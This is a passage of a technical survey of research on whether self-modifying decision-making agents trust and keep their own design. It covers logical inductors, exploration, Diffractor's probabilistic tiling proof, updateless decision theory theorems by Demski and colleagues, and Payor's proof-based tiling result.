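Such a program would need estimates for options it doesn't take. If the program is deterministic and the inductor can prove that the truck will take the coast road, then "the truck takes the pass" is false, and the inductor's credence in it approaches zero. Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that credences conditional on such a sentence are reasonable. Christiano's credences had the same problem with actions that the agent was certain not to take.

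Acting on an estimate can also make it come true. Suppose an agent sends a delivery truck only when its credence that the delivery will succeed is above 0.5, and the delivery succeeds whenever the truck is sent. A credence near 0 is accurate, since the truck stays in the garage, and so is a credence near 1. The criterion permits either, and self-trust holds for both. If a successful delivery is worth 100 points, an inductor whose credence stays near 0 gives up 100 points each day, although its estimates are correct and no trader can profit from them.

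## First attempts at self-trusting expected-utility agents, 2018

The self-trust theorem for logical inductors doesn't help an agent that never sends its truck out, because the agent's estimates are already right about everything it does. The agent would also need good estimates of the options its later self rejects before leaving decisions to that self. Another difficulty is that choosing an option can change its value. In 2018, two posts on a research forum tried to prove that an agent that maximizes expected utility would keep its design despite these difficulties.

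### Options the agent never takes

By May 2017, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* had shown that such an agent can fail at a trivial choice. Each day the agent takes either $5 or $10, and its utility is the amount it takes. It uses a logical inductor to estimate its expected utility conditional on taking each amount, then takes the amount with the higher estimate. With some logical inductors, the agent takes $5 forever.

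Such an inductor's market starts with one trader that owns most of the money. The trader bets that the agent will get 5 if it takes the $5 and nothing if it takes the $10. The agent relies on these estimates and takes the $5. The bet about the $10 is void because the agent didn't take the $10, so the trader loses nothing and makes the same two bets the next day. Traders with better estimates have too little money to move the price.

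One reader suggested funding traders that bet on every action, so that the inductor always gives each action some probability. But this wouldn't bankrupt the rich trader, since its false bet stays void until the agent actually takes the $10. Another commenter pointed out that an inductor would get this case right if it followed elementary logic and gave probability 1 to everything already proved. But an agent needs an inductor mainly for choices whose results it can't prove and has to learn from experience.

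### Exploring at random

A common remedy, *epsilon exploration*, makes the agent take every action with at least a small probability ε, whatever its estimates. This ε is separate from the tolerance, which is how far off an estimate may be. If ε is 1%, the rich trader keeps losing its bet on the $10 until it can no longer set the price. The share of days on which the agent takes $5 then repeatedly falls back to about 1% or less.

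Exploration is dangerous if some action is disastrous, because an agent that makes enough decisions will almost certainly try it.

Exploration can also teach the agent something false about its deliberate choices. Suppose a predictor pays the agent a bonus of $100 times the predictor's credence that the agent will take the $5. The predictor is no more powerful than the agent and can't tell when the agent will explore. If the agent takes the $5 on 99% of days, it normally gets $5 + $99 = $104. When it explores by taking the $10, it gets $10 + $99 = $109, so it learns to prefer the $10. As it switches, the predictor's credence falls to 0.01, and the agent ends up with $10 + $1 = $11. Exploring the $5 now yields only $5 + $1 = $6, which seems to confirm that the $10 is better.

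The agent's records are accurate, but they come from random actions the predictor couldn't foresee, and the agent uses them to judge habitual behavior the predictor can foresee. For the same reason, an exploring agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it.

A predictor powerful enough to foresee explorations would remove this error, but the agent may still want to change how it decides. Suppose the agent will see a coin toss that the predictor won't. After heads, the agent gets $100 if the predictor expects it would have taken the $5 after tails. The agent has no reason to take the $5 after tails, and after heads it can no longer affect what it would have done after tails, so it takes the $10 either way and never gets the $100. Before the toss, it would gain by committing to take the $5 after tails, which costs $5 half the time and earns $100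 the other half, for an average gain of $47.50. Poker players have a similar problem, because a player who bets only on strong hands reveals their strength by betting.

The agent can solve this case by choosing a policy in advance, using the beliefs it had before it saw the coin. Decision theories that work this way are called *updateless*, and Demski and colleagues later studied tiling for several of them. But if the agent learns the result by calculating it instead of observing it, it needs to know what it would have believed before calculating, and a logical inductor has no fixed prior to return to.

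### A theorem for a fixed number of turns

The first of the 2018 posts, dated June 14, presented a tiling theorem and credited it only to "Sam". On each turn, the agent takes action 0 or action 1. Its utility lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the infinite sequence of its actions. A program can compute this utility to any desired precision from enough of the early actions. For each possible action, the agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the utility of its past actions followed by that action and then by whatever it will do later. It takes the action with the higher estimate, or 0 if the estimates are equal.

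This agent has a formula for utility and can plug in the action it didn't take, so it doesn't need to explore and would take the $10.

Later actions make less and less difference to total utility, so in the limit any rule would look as good as any other. To avoid this, the proof measures each gain as a fraction of the most that the remaining actions could still change utility. If they can change it by at most 0.001, a gain of 0.0005 counts as one half.

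The theorem's key assumption is

Eₜ[U(past, my actions from now on)] ≈ Eₜ[U(past, a, my later actions)],

where a is the action that the agent in fact takes on turn t. On the left, the agent considers acting in the abstract, without saying which action it will take. If it is about to take action 1 and expects a utility of 0.7 from doing so, it should also expect 0.7 from "I take an action". The assumption has to hold even if other actions replace the agent's most recent ones, up to a fixed number of turns c. For c = 10, the post counts 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such conditions. Their errors must all shrink at least as fast as some bound that a program can compute efficiently.

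Let B be any efficiently computable rule that gives an action for every turn. According to the theorem, in the limit the agent expects at least as much utility from its own choices as from following B for c turns and then choosing for itself.

The proof for a single turn starts from the key assumption, which implies that the agent's estimate for its own choice is close to its estimate for the specific action it takes. That estimate is at least as high as the one for the specific action B takes, or the agent would have taken that action instead. Since the agent can compute what B does, it has nearly the same estimate for "B's action" as for the specific action B takes.

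To extend this to more turns, suppose that following B for k turns looks no better than the agent's own choices. An inductor's present estimate is close to the estimate it expects to have later, so the agent can consider what it will think after those k turns. By the single-turn argument, its own choice will then look at least as good as B's next action, so following B for k + 1 turns looks no better today than following it for k. The key assumption has to cover altered histories because the past by then includes B's actions. The post's author had not rigorously checked the step that carries small errors in later estimates back into present ones.

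### Obstacles to a more general theorem

The agent has to write out B's actions before it can compare them with its own, which it can't do if B reacts to a complicated environment or to the agent's future estimates. So the theorem lets an agent trust its own judgment over a rule only if it can simulate that rule. This excludes the rivals that matter most to an agent considering a smarter successor. The theorem also requires the agent to replace "whatever I do later" with specific actions. The Vingean principle was meant to avoid both requirements.

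The number of turns c has to stay fixed as well. Suppose the proof requires t conditions on day t, and the tth condition takes 2ᵗ days to become approximately true. On day 1,000, only nine of the 1,000 required conditions hold. The post compares the agent to a swimmer who is sure that swimming steadily would reach a distant island, but stays ashore because each later self might stop. If the swim takes 1,000 strokes and the swimmer has a 99.9% chance of continuing at each one, the chance of finishing is only 37%.

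A utility formula that takes only the agent's actions as input leads to *causal decision theory*, which rates an action by what it causes and treats earlier predictions as fixed. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes, because doing so yields $1,000 more whatever the prediction was. The predictor expected this, so the closed box is empty.

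A predictor can make the key assumption fail too. Suppose the agent calls heads or tails and wins only if a perfect predictor did not foresee its call. It always loses, so it expects 0 from "I make a call". But after each loss it calculates that the other call would have won, and eventually it expects 0.5 from heads and 0.5 from tails. It then has good reason to turn itself into an agent whose calls the predictor doesn't foresee.

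*Evidential decision theory* instead rates an action by the utility the agent expects given that it takes that action. This accounts for predictors but does badly with long plans. If a plan consists of ten unusual actions, and the agent would take each only 1% of the time, independently, the plan has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Conditioning on the plan means dividing by that probability, which turns tiny errors into huge ones.

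An inductor also lacks information about which mathematical sentence describes the agent's situation, and after 100 turns there are about 10³⁰ possible histories. The theorem therefore gives the traders a list of the agent's past actions. If the agent remembered only the last few and described the rest as "whatever I did", the proof would cover only about as many turns as the agent remembered. If the agent later forgot the start of a trial of B, it would assume that it had been acting as usual.

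### An agent that copies its rivals

By August 2018, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor had posted *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, which drops the requirement to write out a rival's whole plan. A policy here is a program that outputs an action and the policy for the next turn, so every turn includes a handoff. The agent chooses the action x and successor π with the highest value of

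Eₙ[U(past actions, x, actions of π and its successors) | I take x].

Diffractor wanted to show that M, the policy that chooses this way, never prefers a successor of another design, R, to a successor that also uses M. The argument needs four assumptions.

One assumption is the *equality of abstract and concrete utility*, a conditional form of the earlier theorem's key assumption. Given that M takes a particular action, the utility it expects from acting in the abstract must equal the utility it expects from that action. Because M conditions on its own action, it no longer overrates its calls against the perfect predictor. It expects to lose whether it conditions on calling heads or on calling tails. Diffractor thought that a logical inductor probably satisfies this assumption in the limit, since a trader could profit from any difference by buying the cheaper of the two contracts, selling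 the more expensive one and waiting for the agent to act.

*Fairness* means that, if later actions are held fixed, learning that M takes an action doesn't change how good that action would be. A predictor that punishes whatever M does violates fairness, because any action becomes bad if M takes it.

*Strategy-stealing* means that if M hasn't handed over to R, then on the next turn it can compute R's action and choose R's successor as its own. Diffractor illustrates this with a world that rewards the agent for doing the hamster dance. Suppose M is 90% sure that the next step is to move its left arm, and certain that another policy will make the correct step. If a correct step is worth 1, M expects 0.9 from moving its left arm and 1 from letting the other policy act, even if that policy would also move the left arm. M therefore has a reason to hand over. If it could compute the other policy's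 next move, it could copy the move without handing over.

*Conditional future-trust* lets the present agent adopt its successor's estimates while supposing that some statement φ is true:

Eₙ₋₁[Eₙ[U] | φ] = Eₙ₋₁[U | φ].

Diffractor calls this "emphatically false in general". The mountain pass example shows why. The pass is worth 100 in clear weather and nothing in a storm. Let φ be the statement that there will be a storm. If the successor hasn't heard the forecast, it rates the pass at 50, so the left side is 50 while the right side is 0. If it knows about the storm, both sides are 0. Diffractor therefore requires the successor to be certain of φ exactly when φ is true. Diffractor found the assumption "extremely plausible" with this condition, but didn't know whether logical inductors satisfy it, even in the limit.

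### Why the agent keeps its design

Suppose that on turn n − 1, some action x followed by R looks strictly better than every option that hands over to M. In particular, it looks better than x followed by M. The proof derives a contradiction from this, supposing that the agent takes x:

1. On turn n, M will have computed R's action r and R's successor R₂, and it will have the pair (r, R₂) among its options. This uses strategy-stealing.
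2. M picks the option it rates highest, so it rates its choice at least as high as (r, R₂).
3. By the equality of abstract and concrete utility, M's rating of its choice equals its estimate for "M does whatever it does".
4. M's rating of (r, R₂) is conditional on M taking r. By fairness, dropping this condition doesn't change the rating.
5. Because M has computed what R does, that rating equals its estimate for "R does whatever it does". This uses strategy-stealing again.
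6. So if the agent takes x, its later estimate for M will be at least as high as its later estimate for R. The agent can prove this on turn n − 1, and it adjusts its expectations to match.
7. Let φ be "I take x", which M will have observed by turn n. By conditional future-trust, the agent's present expectation given x is also at least as high for M as for R, which contradicts the starting point.

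If the assumptions hold on every turn and M wins ties, an agent that starts with M keeps M forever. The agent doesn't have to predict its own later actions, because steps 3 and 7 let it rely on whatever M will choose. But it must run every rival policy for a turn, so M needs more computing power than its rivals, and the proof doesn't cover a rival too complex for M to run.

Step 2 fails if M explores at random, because an exploring agent sometimes takes an option it doesn't rate highest. Like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, M would rather hand control to a copy that doesn't explore. But without exploration, M's conditional estimates for actions it never takes can be as wrong as the estimate for the $10. They can also become self-fulfilling. If M believes that only a cosmic ray damaging its hardware could make it choose the pass, it will expect the pass to go badly, never choose it,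 and never find out otherwise.

Exploring less and less often only partly helps. According to Diffractor, the logical inductor's guarantees for conditional estimates apply only if the probabilities of taking the action add up to infinity over all turns. A probability of 1/n on turn n is enough, and produces about 14 explorations on average in the first million turns. A probability of 1/n² is too low, since it produces fewer than two explorations on average over all turns. At either rate, M still has a reason to replace itself with a copy that doesn't explore.

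The proof also requires exact equalities, which an inductor only approaches. Diffractor hoped that looking one turn ahead would stop errors from building up over a long chain, but a simple calculation suggests that they still can. Suppose four conditions can each be off by 0.01: the equality of abstract and concrete utility, fairness, and future-trust for each of the two policies. R could then look better than M by 0.04 without being better.

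M could ignore gains of up to 0.04, but its successor would then do the same and might choose an option 0.04 below the best, so R could look better today by 0.08. As with other chains of handoffs, the total margin stays small only if the errors shrink. If they stay at 0.01, 25 handoffs require a margin of 1, the whole range of possible utility.

### Objections from readers

One commenter argued that fairness didn't need to be a separate assumption, since Diffractor had already made utility depend only on actions. Diffractor replied that the environment could contain a built-in prediction of what M would do. Utility would still depend only on the agent's actions, but learning that M takes x would make x look worse. The commenter accepted this and restated the assumption as a requirement that the utility of a sequence of actions, which the agent is uncertain about, be uncorrelated with facts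 about what certain policies output.

The same commenter doubted conditional future-trust, because an inductor never becomes certain of a true sentence that its proof system can't settle. Diffractor answered that the proof uses the assumption only for statements such as "I took x", and agreed that the agent must already have settled them by turn n. Diffractor was also less confident than before that the property holds for every condition.

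The commenter proposed moving φ inside the later estimate, so that the agent would consider what its successor would expect given φ. Diffractor said this wouldn't work, because the original agent supposes φ throughout the proof and has to keep supposing φ when it returns to its present estimates.

They also disagreed about searching through policies. The commenter thought sequences of actions were easier to search than programs, because there are infinitely many programs and a search through them might never end. Diffractor intended M to search only a limited set of programs that finish in reasonable time, adding more as it went on. The commenter objected that every program in such a set might be far from optimal. In that case, the proof would show that M keeps its design but not that it performs well.

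### Assumptions about the world and about belief

Whether an environment is fair depends on whether it penalizes the agent's way of deciding. The agent can learn this, but better estimates won't change it. The formal condition is about the agent's expectations, so an agent that wrongly suspects a predictor of penalizing its way of deciding may also abandon its design.

Both the equality of abstract and concrete utility and conditional future-trust concern whether the agent's estimates are consistent with each other. M conditions on its action, so whether the equality holds for M depends mainly on whether its beliefs are consistent. For the agent in the June theorem, the equality also depends on the world, because a perfect predictor can make it false. Demski and colleagues later assumed trust in the successor's choice more directly, through Faith in Joint Argmax.

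Strategy-stealing depends on what the agent can compute and which options it has. An agent in a fair world, with perfectly consistent estimates, may still hand control to the policy that encodes the hamster dance if it can't work out the next step in time.

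## Theorems for agents that maximize expected utility, 2025–2026

An agent that sees how a fair coin lands before it chooses may wish it had committed itself earlier, for example to a promise that would cost $5 if the coin landed one way and earn $100 if it landed the other. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself, so it doesn't tile. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT), in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. Intuitively, this agent doesn't need to make commitments. Demski and colleagues set out to prove this in March 2025. As far as they knew, nobody had yet published a tiling theorem for UDT.

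### Deciding from the prior

Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging*, also from 2009, is the standard illustration. Omega, a perfect predictor of the agent's behavior, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that would pay gets 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average, while one that would refuse gets nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so both causal and evidential decision theory advise against it. An updateless agent pays because it evaluates "pay after heads" using the probabilities it had before the toss.

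Let p be those prior probabilities, u the agent's utility, and π* the agent's own name for its policy, which assigns an action to every observation. "π*(o) = a" then means "I do a when I observe o". Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time:

π*(o) = the action a with the highest E_p(u | π*(o) = a).

His second version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

π* = the policy π with the highest E_p(u | π* = π).

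Dai introduced UDT 1.1 in 2010 because UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 presses green twice. UDT 1.0 evaluates each press separately. If it assigns probability q to pressing red in the other round, regardless of what it does in this one, the expected payoff is $5q for red and $10(1 − q) for green, so it presses red whenever q is above two thirds.

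### Two short theorems

In Demski and colleagues' formalism, a self-modifying action forces the policy to include particular responses to particular observations. Each such action has a double that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also make the same motions without changing its wiring. A policy's *effective* version replaces self-modifying actions with their doubles and includes the forced responses from the start, so it behaves the same outwardly without modifying itself.

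Like Diffractor's 2018 proof, these theorems assume that the world is fair, meaning that it doesn't penalize an agent for how it decides. For UDT 1.1, this means that two policies with the same effective behavior have the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy then has the same expected utility as its effective version, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 makes all its decisions in a single calculation, so no decision has to rely on another. A powerful agent can't work this way, because it has to do some of its thinking when a situation arises.

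Their second theorem covers UDT 1.0 and adds an assumption called Policy Coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good as the action the agent actually takes. The agent with the buttons can violate this, since pressing green twice is the better policy but a single green press may look worse than a red one. If the assumption holds, the effective version of the agent's policy is as good as the policy itself, so at every observation the effective version offers an ordinary action at least as good as any self-modification the agent might choose. Demski and colleagues object that this nearly assumes what they wanted to explain, since the agent's trust in itself follows from the assumption that it thinks its decisions are good.

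### Trusting a choice without naming it

The third theorem also covers UDT 1.0, but it requires the agent to reason about how it will choose. Suppose the agent could rewrite its program tonight to take the coast road on any morning with a storm forecast. Call tonight's observation o, the forecast o′, the rewrite m, its harmless double m̂, and the forced action b.

V(a) is the expected utility of doing a tonight, and V(a, b) is the expected utility of doing a tonight and b after the forecast. Both use the prior p. Throughout, a stands for an ordinary action, not a self-modifying one. The proof also needs two ways to describe the morning's action without naming it:

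- J is whichever action belongs to the best pair, meaning the pair (a, b) with the highest V(a, b).
- S is whichever action UDT 1.0 would pick after the forecast, rating that action on its own.

The agent may know these descriptions without knowing which road each one refers to. V(a, J) is the agent's expected utility if it does a tonight and then does whatever fits the description J in the morning.

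| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modification fixes one ordinary action after one other observation | m sets π*(o′) = b, with o′ different from o |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing an action is worth the same as performing the harmless double and taking that action anyway | V(m) = V(m̂, b) |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The unnamed action from the best pair is worth at least as much as the best pair of named actions | max V(a, J) ≥ max V(a, b) |
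| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the action that is best on its own also belongs to the best pair | p(S = J) = 1 |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, whatever action results | p(π*(o′) = S) = 1 |

The proof is a chain of comparisons:

1. V(m) = V(m̂, b), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. V(m̂, b) is at most the highest V(a, b) for this b, because m̂ is one of the ordinary actions.
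3. That is at most the highest V(a, b) for any b.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, that is at most the highest V(a, J).
5. By Action Coordination, the highest V(a, J) equals the highest V(a, S).
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent will do S anyway, so supposing that it does S changes nothing. The highest V(a, S) therefore equals the highest V(a).

So V(m) is no higher than the value of the best ordinary action, and the agent has no strict preference for rewriting itself. The agent never has to predict which action it will take, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle.

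Steps 5 and 6 rely on what the agent is certain of, which is safe only for actions it gives a nonzero probability of taking. Something the agent was certain of may no longer hold conditional on an action with probability zero. The agent that kept undervaluing the $10 it never took had a similar problem.

The theorem also covers only a narrow class of self-modifications. Limited Self-Modification excludes any rewrite that changes more than one response. This rules out making the truck take the coast road whatever the weather, which would change its response to two forecasts. It also rules out installing another way of making decisions, if that would change more than one response. Demski and colleagues call the restriction severe and expect to relax it. But they think some limit will remain for agents that learn, because an agent can't learn how good a permanent change is when its consequences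 never end. Their formalism also treats every self-modification as certain to work, which leaves out hardware faults.

In their appendix, Demski and colleagues prove a variant with a simpler coordination assumption, which is that learning what the agent does in one situation never changes the best action in another. The button example always violates this assumption, because the best press is green if the other press is green and red if the other is red. Action Coordination can still hold in the example, because green belongs to the best pair and is also the best individual press as long as the agent assigns a probability below two thirds to the other press being red.

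### Valuing a choice before making it

Demski and colleagues consider Faith in Joint Argmax a weakness of the theorem. Under this assumption, the agent needn't know which action it will choose, but it must either know that action's value exactly or overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and say it almost violates the Vingean principle.

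For example, suppose utility runs from 0 to 1. Tonight, after a storm forecast, the agent values taking the coast road at 0.60 and the pass at 0.40. It will have to redo the calculation in the morning, and it thinks there is a 10% chance it will make a mistake and take the pass. It therefore values "whatever I choose" at 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.58. Forcing the coast road tonight looks better by 0.02, so the agent wants to rewrite itself to guarantee that choice.

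The assumption can allow for this error by requiring only that

max V(a, J) ≥ max V(a, b) − ε.

Step 4 of the proof then adds ε, and no other step multiplies it, so the conclusion becomes

V(m) ≤ max V(a) + ε.

In the example ε is 0.02, and the self-modification looks better by at most 0.02.

UDT 1.0 takes the option with the highest estimate, so it will still modify itself for a gain of 0.02. The bound does rule out any self-modification that would use up more than ε of utility to carry out. But if one point of utility on this scale is worth $1 million, the agent would pay up to $20,000 to keep its later self from making the decision.

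The assumption also limits error in only one direction, so an overconfident agent can tile. An agent that values "whatever I choose" at 0.65, when its choices will average 0.55, satisfies the assumption even with zero tolerance. It sees nothing to gain from forcing the coast road at 0.60, although that would be an improvement.

### Claims that the error can vanish

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* contains this ε-version of the theorem. The write-up is on a personal website and shows no sign of peer review. It is undated but cites a manuscript from September 2025, so it is later than that. The site's owner is a doctoral student in mathematics who gives only the name Ed. Ed is probably Eduard Kapelko, the sole author of *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), because the site lists a paper on "cyclic ablation" as one of Ed's projects.

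Ed also allows for doubt about the last two assumptions. If two descriptions of an action agree except when some event fails, replacing one with the other changes the expected utility by at most the sum of the probabilities of failure given each description. Suppose both probabilities are 0.01 for Action Coordination and also for Knowledge of Decision Procedure. Each assumption then adds at most 0.02. If Faith in Joint Argmax also has an error of 0.02, the self-modification could look better by as much as 0.06.

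These fixed-error results hold up when checked. The more ambitious claim is that the errors shrink to zero on average as the agent learns.

Ed's argument uses the agents from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), which are designed for decisions that involve unfinished calculations. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* considers hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended action and a predicted reward. It must test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose actions deliver the high rewards predicted. Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent with limited computing power can meet this standard.

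Suppose the best pair of actions yields an average reward of 0.60. If a hypothesis recommends this pair and predicts at least 0.59, the pair will earn more than that on average in testing, so the agent must eventually expect at least 0.59 from its own choices. The standard also requires that the agent not expect more, on average over time, than it receives. Its average reward therefore rises to at least 0.59. The same argument applies to 0.599 and every other value below 0.60, so the average shortfall from the best pair, called *regret*, shrinks to zero.

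But regret measures how well the agent chooses, whereas Faith in Joint Argmax concerns how it values a choice it hasn't identified. An agent could choose the best pair every day and still value "whatever I choose" at 0.58 beforehand, so its regret would be zero but ε would still be 0.02. A good learner might well correct this, but Ed treats regret and ε as the same without proving that they are.

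Another gap is that one of Ed's lemmas doesn't seem to cover the actions the agent rejects, though the agent has to compare its choice with them. The lemma shows that the agent's doubts about an assumption fade, given any event whose probability doesn't approach zero. If the event's probability does approach zero, the doubts given that event may stay large. For example, if the agent gives a probability of 0.001 both to the event and to the assumption being false, it could still be certain that the assumption is false given the event. Ed assumes elsewhere that the agent's policy is deterministic, so in the limit every action it rejects has probability zero.

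The main version of the argument also assumes that the agent's best action is not a self-modification. This assumption is very close to the conclusion, so the argument mostly has to show that the agent's estimates become accurate enough to reflect it.

A further premise is *branch independence*, which means that what the agent does in one situation is no evidence about what it does in another. In Ed's example of why this matters, one action yields 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does in the other situation, and a second action yields 0.8 or 0.1. The first is better by 0.1 either way. But if an agent that takes the first action always gets its lower value, and one that takes the second always gets its higher value, the first is worth 0.2 and the second 0.8. Ed says this work "closes the task of weakening omniscience completely" when branches are independent.

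For other cases, Ed offers two alternatives. One replaces branch independence with a condition that the agent can check for itself, but it may leave the agent with a policy that isn't the best overall. The other has the agent explore by trying every pair of actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently. The agent doesn't have to carry out an irreversible rewrite, because Fine-Grained Fairness makes the rewrite worth the same as a harmless pretend rewrite together with the forced action. For example, to find out what it would gain by forcing the coast road, the agent can pretend to rewrite itself and then take the coast road. This second alternative drops the assumption that the best action is an ordinary one, but an agent that acts only once can't use it.

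Even if every proof were repaired, showing that average loss tends to zero would be a weak guarantee for a permanent change. Suppose an agent makes the worst possible choice on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, losing a full point each time, and chooses perfectly on all other days. It makes 20 bad choices in the first million days, so its average loss is 0.00002. The average approaches zero even though the agent never stops making the worst possible choice. Its good record on other days would not protect it if an irreversible rewrite were available on one of the bad days.

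*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers a self-modifying agent that can change how it learns by choosing whichever change scores best on the data so far. The agent may overfit by choosing a change that suits that data only by chance. Its performance is guaranteed to carry over to new data only if all the predictors it could reach through its modifications stay within a fixed limit on complexity. Tiling theorems have no such condition because they concern whether an agent wants to change, not whether its evidence for changing is good.

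### Updating on the results of thinking

Theorem 3 requires an agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest that Christiano's self-referential probabilities, which aren't computable, could make this consistent, but they would rather start from logical induction. In 2023, Demski and Martín Soto used additional rationality conditions to define a version of UDT for such an agent, but it wasn't very good and they didn't get a tiling theorem from it.

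UDT makes the agent defer to its earliest beliefs. This is a problem because a logical inductor's first credences can be arbitrary, and so can the commitments it would have made then. Demski and colleagues want an agent that acts on later information whenever it loses nothing by doing so.

The paper illustrates this with a version of counterfactual mugging that uses a biased coin. Every bias is equally likely, and the agent sees several practice tosses before the one that counts. After tails, Omega has two ways to decide whether the agent would have paid after heads.

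In the first version, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after the practice tosses it actually saw. If heads now has probability h, paying is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h dollars, which is positive when h is below 10/11. The agent should therefore pay after eight heads in eight practice tosses, when h is 9/10, but refuse after ten heads in ten, when h is 11/12.

In the second version, Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over every series of practice tosses it might have seen. Deciding to pay after one series therefore also raises the agent's reward after all the others. The coin is fair on average over the possible biases, so each decision to pay is worth 50 − 10h dollars times the probability of that series. This is positive for every h, so the agent should always pay.

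UDT 1.1 gives both answers without any special rule. It uses the evidence from the practice tosses when Omega does and otherwise ignores it. More generally, it acts as if it had updated when its choice in one situation has hardly any effect on the value or probability of the others. Demski and colleagues want the same to be true of information that comes from thinking but don't yet know how to achieve it.

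When an agent learns by thinking, they also treat its complete list of credences as its observation, so a policy now assigns an action to every possible list. UDT therefore needs probabilities for sentences that write out the whole list, but these are far longer than any sentence to which a logical inductor has assigned a credence by that day.

*Bayesian logical induction*, which Sam Eisenstat devised in unpublished work, supplies them. It keeps the inductor's credences in "small" sentences, which the market has priced, apart from some rounding. Changing the credences in "large" sentences doesn't affect whether the algorithm is a logical inductor, so Eisenstat can choose them freely. He chooses them to satisfy two equations, in which P is today's credence and Q is a possible list for tomorrow:

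P(φ | tomorrow's list is Q) = Q(φ),

P(φ) = the sum, over all possible lists Q, of P(tomorrow's list is Q) × Q(φ).

Suppose the agent has credence 0.5 that the shortest parcel route is under 300 km, and that its credence tomorrow will be either 0.8 or 0.4. The second equation requires these values to have probabilities 0.25 and 0.75, since 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. If tomorrow's credence is 0.8, the agent can treat the change as an ordinary Bayesian update on learning its new list. The first equation is van Fraassen's Reflection applied to credences that change through a night of calculation.

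The equations alone don't make these large credences sensible. An agent could satisfy them by being certain that tomorrow's list will be the same as today's. If the list then changed, the agent would be updating on something it had considered impossible. Its small credences, however, would allow for change, because a logical inductor learns that its prices move. Demski and colleagues conclude that Eisenstat's proposal is incomplete.

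Demski and colleagues conjecture that two further requirements will help. One is that the expected value of A + B equals the expected value of A plus that of B. The other, from Soto, is that an agent confident that a statement holds for every x should be about as confident that it holds for any particular x, even when the sentence saying so is too long for the market to have priced. This would let the agent apply what it has learned about its actions to large sentences. They hope that some version of these conditions will yield a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0, which they expect to be "more realistic (if still woefully unrealistic)".

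Another researcher had proposed treating the agent's early beliefs as a program that its later self can query. The program may run for a time proportional to the length of the question. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of π. The question is short but the digit takes a long time to compute, so the early self treats it as a coin toss and the agent pays. If Omega instead asks whether 206,892,346 is even, the early self can answer at once, and the agent keeps its money. To keep the calculation finite, the probability of a sentence may depend only on the probabilities of sentences that the agent can work out first, such as shorter ones. The researcher tried to build an updateless agent this way but ran into many technical problems.

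### The continuing work on proofs

Demski has said he lost interest in the proof-based approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look much less suspicious. He also thinks maximizing expected value describes agents better. In his view, trying to prove that every action is safe is worse than proving safety properties of the whole system, showing that they tile, and checking what happens when the assumptions aren't exactly true.

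A reader asked whether it might be easier to study powerful systems whose basic learning algorithm stays fixed. Demski answered that such a system might contain learned inner agents with their own views about self-improvement. He added that knowing what a system converges to isn't enough, because interesting learning systems take too long to converge. The same objection applies to Ed's averages, which also describe only the long run.

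Demski still expects reasoning related to Löb's theorem to matter for cooperation between agents, and prefers to base that reasoning on Payor's lemma. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes how an agent that meets an unfamiliar program can use logical induction to estimate how likely the program is to cooperate, and revise the estimate while still looking for a proof.

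James Payor, after whom the lemma is named, has continued to work on proof-based tiling. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), he considers a program that has to answer whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts another program as its successor. Its designer wants it and every later program in the chain of successors to accept the chocolate.

The obvious design runs into the Löbian obstacle. In this design, a program accepts a successor if a system T proves that the successor is good, where "good" means that every program in any chain starting with the successor will take the chocolate. The obstacle arises because, to accept a copy of itself, the program would need a proof in T that whatever T proves good is good.

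Payor changes the definition. A program is now good if it takes the chocolate and T *proves* that each successor it accepts is good in this same sense. For a program that accepts exactly the successors T proves good, the second condition becomes

if T proves that X is good, then T proves that X is good.

This is trivially true, so the program can accept a copy of itself. It only has to show today that a proof will exist whenever it accepts a successor, not that all future proofs will be right. Payor notes that someone had suggested the idea 13 years earlier.

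The definition refers to itself, and one reader worried that it might have many solutions, so that programs using different ones would distrust each other. The reader withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that T proves all the solutions equivalent, which helps the agents trust each other.

The new program accepts the old program and every successor the old program would have accepted. But it rejects a program that accepts a successor after proving only that a proof of goodness exists. To approve that program, it would have to infer that T proves a statement from T's proof that the statement is provable, and it can't trust T enough to do so. *Working through a small tiling result* also leaves the designer to assume that T is sound. Without that assumption, the chain of proofs doesn't guarantee that every program in the chain takes the chocolate. Payor calls the solution brittle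 and would like it to emerge from a better theory of self-trust.

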